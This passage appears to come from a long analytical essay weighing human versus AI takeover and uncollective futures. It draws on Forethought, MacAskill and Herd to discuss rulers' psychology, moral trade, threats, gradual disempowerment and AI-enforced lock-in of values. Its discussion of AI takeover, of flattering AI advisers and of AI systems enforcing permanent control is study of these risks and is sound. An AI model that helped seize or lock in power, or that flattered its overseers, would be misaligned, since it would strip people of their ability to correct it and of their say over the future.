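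Davidson thinks selection is, overall, a reason to worry more about AI takeover, but he still leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. One reader considered the same arguments and thought human takeover would be better in expectation, with significant uncertainty. Both views could be reasonable, since the calculations can support either one without unusual inputs.

### What a human ruler would want

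In several replies to the note, commenters argue that even a bad human ruler would want a world with people in it. One argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people. A ruler might want everyone to love him unconditionally or cower in fear, but he couldn't have either if humanity were extinct. An AI, by contrast, might have no use for people.

Another commenter answered that AI could offer a ruler funnier, friendlier and more attractive companions than any human. Conquerors have often spared people because they needed their cooperation. This commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth at will. The first commenter guessed that most people would still prefer human company, but conceded that the other could be right.

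On the linear view, human survival matters much less for V_H than what the ruler does with the rest of the universe. One commenter was also hopeful about that, because tyrants may have terrible plans for the people around them, but few people have strong preferences about other galaxies. Life might therefore be bad near the ruler but pretty good almost everywhere else. A critic replied that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone ought to live, and that a ruler who cared only about his own survival would strip distant galaxies for energy. A ruler with no plans for the galaxies would leave them empty unless he let somebody else use them well.

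### Whether secure power improves people

Davidson observes that people with dark-triad traits often do harm because they gain from it. Someone who ruled the world and could have anything he wanted would gain less from mistreating others, so he might behave better once his power was secure.

Seth Herd develops this idea much further in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026). ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Herd argues that competition for power has corrupted rulers because they could lose it. Many monarchs faced torture and death for themselves and their families if they were overthrown. A ruler protected by a loyal superintelligence would not have that fear, and Herd thinks most people become kinder when they are safe and happy.

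He also attributes much historical suffering to greed and ignorance. Russian nobles, he argues, exploited their serfs mainly to get richer, and rarely out of sadism. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. With AI to do the work and give honest advice, a ruler could make everybody rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd says everything he knows about Russian serfdom came from asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his argument but isn't much evidence for it.

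Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90% to 99%. He puts the chance that the ruler is a truly horrible person, who would create a truly horrible future, at 1% to 10%. He stresses that he is very uncertain and that almost nobody has analysed the question closely.

Even a small chance of a horrible ruler could dominate V_H. Suppose that 95% of rulers would create a future worth 0.3 and the other 5% would create a cruel one. If the cruel future is as bad as the best feasible future is good, it is worth −1 and V_H is 0.235. If it is six times as bad, V_H falls slightly below zero.

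Herd's 90% to 99% for a good outcome isn't an estimate of V_H either, because by a good outcome he means one that both the people living in it and thoughtful people today would largely approve of. A ruler could spend 1% of the universe's resources on making everyone safe and happy and keep the rest for monuments to himself, and the people might be delighted. On a bounded view, this future could be close to the best possible. On a linear view, it would achieve about 1% of what was possible, unless the monuments had value of their own. Herd accepts that a future in which rulers devote a large part, but not all, of their resources to widely shared goals might be a moral tragedy compared with the best outcomes.

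Herd developed his argument in a month-long written debate with a critic who posts as cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). The critic argues that abuse depends mostly on how much power a ruler has over his subjects, citing King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time.

Herd would answer that Leopold wanted rubber and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would need nothing from anyone. But cousin_it observes that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and this didn't protect them. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land. A ruler who controlled galaxies wouldn't have that motive, but he might still prefer newly created beings to humans and give the resources to those beings.

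A commenter on Herd's essay called the argument wishful thinking and summed it up as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that decent people don't hurt others even when they would gain from it, so someone who hurts people for a small gain has already shown what he is like. Herd replied that a ruler doesn't have to be a saint, and will probably help other people if he cares about them even slightly more than he wants them to suffer and would have to give up almost nothing to help them.

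This is Herd's best argument for expecting a human-controlled future to be tolerable. It is weaker on the far larger question of how a ruler would use resources that nobody needs, because a ruler who only slightly prefers that other people be happy may still put his own projects first.

### Reflection and AI advice

A ruler might improve by learning as well as by feeling safe. Herd expects him to spend decades or centuries discussing his values with an honest and extremely competent AI, and to hear plenty of criticism from people. The ruler could tell his AI to soften its criticism, but Herd thinks knowing he had done so would make it harder to deceive himself. Herd expects most people who reflected like this to end up wanting freedom and happiness for everyone, with a lot set aside for themselves.

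In the debate, cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept such an adviser, because rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. A flattering AI could let a ruler lose touch with reality, with other people seeming less and less real to him. Herd concedes in a footnote that rulers may tell their AI to flatter them and that people often double down on bad decisions.

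Another participant in the discussion argued that comfort makes people complacent. He imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who faces challenges or matures only if he asks to. The child probably wouldn't grow into the most moral version of himself, and an adult with unlimited power might not either. A ruler might eventually ask his AI to help him become wiser, but he might first ask for another change to his mind that removes any desire for wisdom.

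Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives further reasons for doubt. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. They ask these advisers how to act on that outlook, but seldom whether it is fundamentally mistaken. A ruler could use superintelligent advisers in the same way. Even if an AI could show that he would change his mind after a million years of thought, he might regard that future self as a stranger and ignore its views.

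Great wealth doesn't seem to make people very generous. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about how someone who owned galaxies would behave, since he would run out of ordinary luxuries to buy long before he ran out of resources. But he might still give little away if he wanted galaxies for their own sake, or wanted to build more shrines to himself.

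Advanced technology does not necessarily make a ruler wiser either. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatical regimes can maintain or advance their technology while wisdom and moral reflection decay. If Herd is right about self-interested rulers, true believers may be the greater danger, because wealth and safety would not remove their reasons for forcing their beliefs on others.

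### Why the number of rulers matters

A future controlled by a few people could lose much of its potential value even if those people were no worse than anyone else. Forethought argues that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. If none of them does, nobody can bargain for it by trading things that matter little on that view for things that matter a great deal.

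The chance that at least one of n rulers holds a view is 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of people who hold it. This assumes that the rulers are a random sample of humanity:

| Share of people who hold the view | One ruler | Ten rulers | A thousand rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

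Having ten rulers instead of one helps a fairly common view a lot, but barely helps a rare view. The last row uses the smallest share of people for which Forethought considers whether bargaining could lead to a nearly ideal future. For a view that rare, even a thousand rulers are almost as bad as one.

Having more rulers doesn't increase the expected share of resources held by people with a given moral view. If one person in 100 holds the view, a single ruler has a 1% chance of holding it and controlling everything. If a thousand rulers divide the resources equally, those who hold the view will reliably control about 1%. The expected value is the same in both cases if value grows in proportion to resources and nobody trades. Moral variety among rulers therefore raises expected value only if a small share of power can achieve a disproportionate amount of good.

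Bargaining could let a group of rulers achieve much of the possible value even if few of them hold the right view. Suppose that a single ruler with the right view achieves all the possible value, a group with at least one such member achieves half through bargaining, and rulers without the view achieve nothing. If one person in 100 holds the view, the expected share of the possible value is 0.01 under one ruler, about 0.05 under ten and 0.5 under a thousand. On the linear view, bargaining might achieve much less than half, because different groups could all want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

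None of this would matter much if careful reflection led nearly everyone to the same moral view and made them want to act on it, because a single ruler could then do as well as a thousand. Forethought considers such agreement unlikely even with superintelligent advice, though it found that a surprising number of readers of early drafts expected it.

The loss of moral variety is a reason to avoid both kinds of takeover, but it doesn't show that human rulers would be worse than AI. A single AI system with one set of goals would represent no more views than a dictator, though an AI that had learned a mixture of human values might represent more.

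Larger groups also contain more bad people, and how much this matters depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose that each ruler independently has a 5% chance of being a sadist. If ten rulers each get a tenth of the universe to use as they like, there is a 40% chance that at least one part will be horrible, although sadists still control 5% of the resources on average. If the ten decide everything by majority vote, the chance that sadists win a majority is about three in a million. The majority-vote result supports Herd's view that a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler.

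But majority voting would also overrule a minority with good views, and the majority might ban something that only the minority values. Dividing the resources protects minorities better but gives any sadist in the group control of a share. The group could try to avoid both problems by letting members use their shares for anything except cruelty, as long as it could enforce that limit.

Real rulers wouldn't be a random sample of humanity. A leader who shared power would probably choose loyal allies who thought like him, and a sadist might choose other sadists. If a thousand rulers were split into ten factions, each with a single set of moral views, they would represent no more views than ten people. The chance that they included a view held by one person in 100 would fall from over 99.9% to about 10%.

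## Estimating what poor collective decisions would cost

If nobody seizes control, far more people will shape the future than any ruling group could include, and they will hold a much wider range of moral views. V_C depends on what they choose to do. The best-known estimate of something close to V_C is about 10% of the value of a best feasible future, which is MacAskill's judgement rather than a measurement. It rests on the claims that very few of the futures people might drift into are nearly as good as the best, and that people probably won't aim for those few.

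### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future *mostly great* if it achieves more than half the value of a best feasible future. They argue that few futures would pass that mark unless people deliberately aimed for the best outcome, whatever it turned out to be. They first point out that, since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, kept women subordinate or punished criminals with great cruelty. Often these wrongs were not obvious at the time, even to the victims.

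Many moral views imply that something similar is happening now. People who care about animals see tens of billions of them living in misery on farms every year. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million killings a year, and many religious believers think most of the world follows the wrong faith. These views can't all be right, but if even one is, most people today are living through a moral catastrophe that they don't recognise.

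Greater wealth might not prevent such mistakes. In the common-sense utopia that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are free to do almost anything that harms no one else. These people might still own digital beings as we own software, and give them much worse lives than those beings could have had. On views that attach special importance to human values, giving digital beings the vote could also be a disaster, because they might soon outnumber humans.

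They could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If friendship, knowledge and freedom matter in themselves, filling other worlds with machines that feel only bliss would waste those worlds. If only experience matters, filling them with art, friendship and achievement would be a mistake, because the same resources could have produced far more bliss. Everyone living in either future might be content with it.

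### Value as a product of factors

A single mistake could do this much damage if the value of the future is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose there are five independent factors, such as how happy people are, how free they are, how they treat digital beings, how many lives there are and how well people use the resources of space. If society reaches 60% of the ideal on each factor, the value of the future is 0.6⁵, or about 8% of the ideal. A society that gets four factors exactly right but scores 5% on the other achieves only 5% of the ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, which can leave their wellbeing closer to average than to that of the best lives.

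In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average future then gets worse as the number of factors grows, even when we measure it against a best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile:

| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible value | Average as a share of best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
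| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether they are independent. For example, a society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably also make better decisions about space. If one random score set all five factors, the average future would be worth about 17% of the best feasible one. If the five factors were independent but added up instead of multiplying, the average would be about 55%. The model therefore illustrates well how a future can do fairly well on every factor and still achieve little, but we can't use it to predict that this will happen.

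It also leaves out any serious effort to find the best outcome and bring it about. The percentages in the table describe what people might get without such an effort, so they are a starting point for V_C.

### Which moral views make near-best futures rare

Someone could object that a very good future is easy to reach, because perhaps little of importance is missing once people are rich, safe and free to live as they like. Moorhouse and MacAskill's measure of value makes this objection hard to dismiss. On their scale, a future is worth 0.6 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who rates common-sense utopia below 0.6 must therefore think this gamble is better than a guaranteed utopia, which many people would find hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious,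 but add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take on other people's behalf.

They respond by asking which moral views would rate a wide range of futures highly. The linear view doesn't, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and on that view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

If a few uses of matter and energy produce far more value than the rest, a civilization that settled every reachable galaxy would still miss most of the possible value unless it devoted most of its resources to almost exactly those uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses probably are that much better, partly because the best experiences seem far better than ordinary good ones. In one survey they cite, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their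 second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but anyone unsure how much better the best uses are should still give some weight to the possibility that they are vastly better.

On the bounded view, poor collective decisions may lose less value, because a modest civilisation might already come close to the upper limit, but this depends on what is bounded. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve that eventually flattens is almost straight over such a small range, so the bounded view then gives much the same results as the linear one.

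Suppose instead that the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good things, such as happy lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Let x be the number of star systems full of good things, and let their value be

v(x) = 1 − 2^(−x)

One common-sense utopia around a single star is then worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and further stars bring the value ever closer to 1. Suppose that bad things count in the same way, but with a minus sign, and that a civilisation spans all 10²² stars within reach, with two full of suffering and the rest full of happiness. If we value the goods and bads separately and then add the results, we get 1 − 0.75, or 0.25, so the two bad stars remove three quarters of the future's value. If we instead subtract the bads from the goods first and then value what remains, the total is practically 1.

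| Moral view | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Linear | nearly all reachable resources, in close to their best use |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | much the same as the linear view |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, goods and bads valued separately | almost no bad things anywhere |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, bads subtracted first | plenty of good things, and more good than bad |

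Only the last view in the table makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that view implausible. On this view, if happy galaxies exactly offset a million galaxies of suffering, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the view may also favour human extinction, since a tiny chance of a horrific future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

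These are real problems, but the alternatives have strange results too. Anyone who finds it absurd that two bad stars could ruin an otherwise perfect universe has a reason to subtract the bads first. On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. So the argument gives good reason to doubt that a near-best future is easy to reach, but how much to doubt it depends on which of these results a person finds hardest to believe.

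### Whether the ceiling is too high

Another objection is that if the best feasible future is a universe full of the best possible experiences, any future we can realistically imagine will look like a failure. Moorhouse discussed this in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an April 2026 question-and-answer session, where he warned that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best feasible one makes it sound barren. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the maximum could still be far better than today's world, and its joy and freedom would be real.

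This answers the worry that a low V_C means a miserable future, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is in the right place. MacAskill's 10% and the 36-to-1 ratio both depend on how good the best feasible future would be, and nobody can describe that future in any detail.

### Would people come to agree about what matters?

A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. People might likewise find the best futures and choose them. The most direct way would be *moral convergence*, in which people with different starting values reflect, come to the same moral view and act on it.

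People with very different beliefs already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many societies have abandoned slavery and given women more rights, but Forethought doubts that either trend will continue far enough. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who want them may still disagree about what they are ultimately for. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, and AI could let each person do vastly more. Small differences between people's views could then grow large, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

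Past progress also depended partly on victims who could protest, strike and organise. Chickens can't do any of these things, and people could design digital workers that never complain. Modern values may also look like progress simply because we hold them. If a different country had industrialised first or won the Second World War, its values might seem just as natural to people who grew up with them.

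Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth might be so strange and demanding that people would learn it without wanting to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there aren't, nothing guarantees that different people will reach the same moral views. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, or about what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. Each might then consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

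The argument also weakens one reason for preferring human control to AI control. Shared human nature may lead most people to value kindness, but it is probably too vague to make them all want to use a galaxy in exactly the same way. Forethought therefore thinks it less likely that humans would converge only with one another than that almost nobody would converge, or that many humans, AIs and aliens would.

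A slower process might still favour people with good aims. Those who care about the distant future tend to save and invest more, so they could come to own a growing share of the world's wealth. But very patient people can be completely wrong about what matters. If people divided up the resources of space within a few decades of building advanced AI, patient investors might also have too little time to catch up.

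### Trade between moral views

Full agreement may not be necessary. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, someone who cares a lot about litter could agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares a lot about recycling stops dropping litter.

The same kind of bargain could protect digital minds even if most people cared nothing about them. Suppose a minority that cares about their welfare owns 5% of the world's resources, and the majority owns the other 95% and employs digital workers. Treating these workers well would cost the majority 1% of what it owns, or just under 1% of the world's resources. If the minority pays the majority 1.5% of the world's resources to do so, the majority makes a profit, the minority keeps 3.5%, and all the workers have good lives. The minority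 gets nearly everything it wanted because the majority has no strong reason to refuse.

The bargain becomes much harder if treating the workers well is expensive. If it cost 20% of the majority's resources, the minority could pay for good treatment for only about a quarter of the workers, even if it spent everything it had.

Groups can also trade because they want different parts of the universe. One group might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about the rest, while total utilitarians want as many happy beings as possible and don't mind where those beings live. If the first group takes our galaxy and the second takes all the others, each gets almost everything it values. AI could make such agreements easier to find and enforce.

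Two groups with linear views can gain much less from trading with each other. Suppose that one group wants to fill the universe with bliss and another with works of art, and that each owns half the galaxies. Without trade, each achieves 50% of its ideal. Trade would help only if they could find a hybrid, perhaps blissful artists, that both rated above 50%. If both rated it at 60%, each would gain ten percentage points. But if each group wants one very specific arrangement of matter, a compromise will probably be almost worthless to both. Similar aims don't necessarily help. Two religions that want to devote the universe to different gods can gain less from trading with each other than either can from trading with environmentalists.

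If the correct view is linear, a lot therefore depends on how much its supporters own before any trade. Forethought roughly guesses that these supporters will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear aims as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 held the correct view, its supporters would be about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies. Few people now want anything on that scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But this advantage could disappear if very rich people began to want galaxies for themselves.

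People also need ways to pay together for things that none of them would buy alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term *moral public good* for something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 100 people values a dollar spent on themselves at 1 and a dollar anyone spends on the shared cause at 0.02. Nobody has a reason to give alone. But if all 100 agree to give a dollar, each person gives up 1 in value and gets 2. Without a way to make such agreements, a society may spend almost everything on private luxuries even though everyone in it would prefer a different result.

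### Whether self-interest could be enough

Perhaps the best future could come about without anyone aiming at it. Few people have tried to make the whole world rich, but it has become far richer because people who wanted money for themselves could often get it by trading and working together. Forethought considers whether the pursuit of happiness could have a similar effect. It might, if good experiences are what matters and anyone who has one can recognise how good it is, because people looking for a better life would then find the best experiences.

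People looking for a better life for themselves would have little reason to create more happy beings unless they gained from it, and they might create unhappy ones to serve them. The best experiences may also require minds so different from ours that nobody could become one and remain the same person, in which case these people would have no reason to create such minds.

Something similar applies to goods that are useful as well as valuable. Almost any civilisation will want knowledge, for example, so a future that nobody steers will probably contain a lot of it. But a civilisation that wants knowledge only because it is useful will acquire less than one that wants as much as possible. So self-interest is a good reason to expect V_C to be above zero, but a weak reason to expect it to be near 1.

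### How bargaining could fail

Forethought considers trade the most promising route to a mostly great future, but trade works only if the people who would benefit have something to bargain with. A concentration of power, such as rule by a small group, could leave them with nothing. Even if power remains widely spread, bargaining could go wrong in several ways.

Threats are probably the most damaging problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, which would put them at a disadvantage.

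Even a few carried-out threats could greatly reduce the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness. MacAskill's personal estimate, from draft work, is that bad things should get about four to ten times as much weight as good ones. Suppose that bargaining would otherwise produce a future worth 0.5, but people use 2% of all resources to carry out threats. If each unit used this way does ten times as much harm as its best use would do good, the loss is 0.2, and the future is worth about 0.3. At 5%, the loss would cancel out the full 0.5. Forethought says it has not looked into threats in depth, and there is little public research on them, partly because spreading the idea could make threats more common. Any estimate of V_C that relies on trade therefore lacks a reliable figure for this potentially large loss.

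Voting could also remove the gains from trade, because a majority of voters, like a majority within a group of rulers, could ban what a minority values most. People may also vote to show loyalty to their social group. If supporting a candidate's plan for distant galaxies became a sign of that loyalty, the plan could win an election without many voters having thought about whether it was good.

The timing of a bargain also matters. Most people today would probably be delighted to trade a claim on a distant galaxy for a long, healthy and comfortable life for themselves and their family. If they made that deal now, people with large moral ambitions could get most of space while giving up very little. Once everyone is already healthy and rich, they have less reason to trade. But bargaining early may not be wisest, because people would have less time to find out what they want.

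### Competition that nobody controls

People might agree about what they want and still not get it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land. Farming societies therefore tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

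Advanced AI could speed up this process. Digital minds that copy themselves could evolve to work harder or to fear poor performance, and might eventually lose any trait that didn't help them compete, including consciousness. In space, civilisations that spent all their resources on expanding could outcompete those that spent theirs on art or happiness.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse. Countries could agree to do the same without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

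P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% for the three conditions gives 21%. Someone could get below 1% by being 80% sure that each condition fails even if the earlier ones hold, which gives 0.2³, or 0.8%. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but he does argue that dismissing the danger requires a lot of confidence about how the distant future will be organised.

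He also gives reasons for hope. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though he thinks this makes them less competitive, so competition doesn't decide everything. AI systems that never age might also preserve a society's values for a very long time. And an evolutionary future could still be good, since evolution has already produced a world with many good things. If competition reduced the value of 21% of futures from 0.3 to 0.1, V_C would fall by only about 0.04, or by about 0.06 if it made those futures worthless.

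### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control through gradual disempowerment. Institutions currently depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people at least as much as elections do. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have some reason to educate people and avoid enraging them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%.

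If AI does nearly all the work, governments will depend less on their citizens, and harmful ideologies will be less likely to die out. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to listen less to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could behave the same way. An ideology that destroys its followers has usually died with them, but one that spreads among AI systems could survive even if it were terrible for humans.

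People could try to use one institution to correct another. If AI took everyone's job, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would depend on the government for income while the government no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, making the process harder to reverse.

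The comparison with oil states only partly supports this argument. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil. This suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before it stops needing its people's work. Citizens with strong rights and a share in the ownership of AI might keep their influence, while those with neither would find it hard to gain them later. Nobody yet knows which outcome would be more common, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely gradual disempowerment is.

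### Where the 10% figure comes from

In an earlier book, MacAskill thought the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential if humanity survived. The case for convergence and trade raised his estimate closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These changes came from considering arguments rather than new data. They also fit the two steps of the estimate, since he became more hopeful mainly by considering how people might hit a narrow target.

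A simple formula shows how the steps combine. Let s be the probability that people successfully steer towards a very good future, H the value of the future if they do, and L its value if they don't. Then

V_C = s·H + (1 − s)·L

Suppose H is 0.6 and L is 0.05, as in the toy model with five factors. V_C is then about 0.06 if s is 1%, 0.11 if s is 10%, and 0.22 if s is 30%. Someone who expects a narrow target but has moderate faith in moral trade could therefore reasonably choose a figure twice MacAskill's.

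His 10% figure is for Flourishing, which includes some takeovers, so it isn't exactly V_C. If one in ten of the futures it covers were takeovers worth 0.02 on average, the rest would have to average about 0.11 to give 10% overall. Extinction from other causes would bring V_C down slightly. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the figure.

Futures worse than extinction could matter more. MacAskill's essays concentrate on making good futures better. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued that future people will differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse answered that there are coherent reasons to be more hopeful, for example if future people keep reflecting on what is valuable, but added that he and MacAskill don't consider negative futures very unlikely. If 3% of futures without a takeover were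 as bad as the best feasible future is good, and the rest were worth 0.10 on average, V_C would be about 0.07.

Another participant accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether people should aim for it. Forethought's essays compare a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. The participant would rather improve the ship, meaning institutions and people's moral abilities, so that society keeps moving towards better waters even if it never finds the island. He argued that if people will probably miss the island, they should at least make sure they end up somewhere good. The two aims could sometimes conflict. For example, putting one group in charge might slightly raise the chance of a near-best future while making most other futures worse.

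Moorhouse agreed that a strategy aimed only at the best futures could do more harm than good. He hopes the two approaches will mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. MacAskill's goal is close to the participant's. He wants to reach what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without first deciding what they are.

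An expected-value calculation includes both kinds of improvement. If institutions raised L from 0.05 to 0.08 and s stayed at 10%, V_C would rise by 0.027. Raising s from 10% to 15% would add about the same amount. Better institutions could plausibly do both, because honest debate, protection from threats and fair ways to bargain would make ordinary futures better and help people find the best ones.

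## How long each kind of loss would last

Better institutions and takeovers change the long-term future only if their effects last. Suppose a dictator makes the world worthless for 300 years, after which people recover completely. If civilisation survives for ten million years, he has wasted 0.003% of that time, a tiny loss compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of V_H. But if in year 200 he sent out spacecraft that claimed every reachable galaxy for his followers, his fall a century later would make little difference to the long-term future.

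Effects can far outlive the regime that caused them. A crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 helped wipe out Catharism, a Christian sect, across Europe by 1350. The political power of the medieval popes is long gone, but the sect never recovered. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill looks for events that could easily have gone another way, have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and predictably change the future's expected value. Society can keep changing after such an event. If the US or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but the far future could still depend on which country had dominated.

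Preventing a lasting loss has lasting value only if the alternative would last as well. The philosopher Tarsney calls this condition complement persistence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, and observes that any chance of a reversal works like a discount rate. In an invented example, a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of collapsing in each century, and a free world has a 3% chance of falling to a similar dictatorship. The dictatorship would last 100 centuries on average, but preventing it today would gain only 25 extra centuries of freedom (1/(0.01 + 0.03)), because the free world would probably fall to another dictatorship later. To gain ten million years, the two chances would have to add up to about 0.001% per century.

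### How change could stop

No society has ever been that stable, but MacAskill doesn't think this is strong evidence about the future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Societies have kept changing because people die, their successors disagree with them, and rivals, inventions and disasters upset their plans. Advanced AI could weaken all these causes of change.

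MacAskill considers *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the best discussion of how this might work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all human work.) As Forethought summarises the argument, a dominant power could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution. The power would make all military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. It would store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. The working copies might change as they learned, so it would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in much the same way, if each could verify the goals of the other's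 AI.

Developers would have to give an AI exactly the goal they wanted and confirm that it had that goal, which nobody can do yet. Assadi warns that future systems, if they resemble today's, may find their own workings about as hard to read and edit as we find our brains. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, a writer who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years called his account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to rely on at the time. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied one, but it is an argument about what is possible, and someone would still have to build such a system and keep it working.

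A ruler's control could also last beyond a human lifespan. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a ruler who expected to die could hand control to an AI that had learned his goals from his speech and behaviour.

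Values could become permanent even without an immortal ruler. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and moral progress may work the same way. But most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their values, so new generations might not bring new values. A dictator could make his subjects love him, and then he would not need secret police. A well-meaning democracy could also do lasting harm by giving every new mind the morals of its time. People might edit their own minds too. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to make some of their beliefs unshakeable.

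The first claims to star systems might also be permanent if they are much easier to defend than to attack. Nobody knows whether they will be. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but only in tens of billions of years. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Owners could still trade, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. The first claims could be made early, because Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every reachable galaxy at close to the speed of light would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

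The shocks that ended past regimes may also become rarer. Once a society has discovered nearly everything it can, no invention will upset the balance of power, and better forecasts would help its leaders avoid disasters and mistakes. A world government would have no foreign enemies. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could let its science and economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that avoiding all change is easier than picking out the dangerous changes. But a lack of competition could weaken such a state. Robin Hanson, another economist, points out that firms, legal systems and software seem to decay with age, and a world government might too. Comparing AI systems with an original copy could keep their goals from drifting, but the institutions around them might still decay.

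### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses *lock-in escape velocity* for the point at which a ruler with a short hold on power can keep extending it. For example, leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

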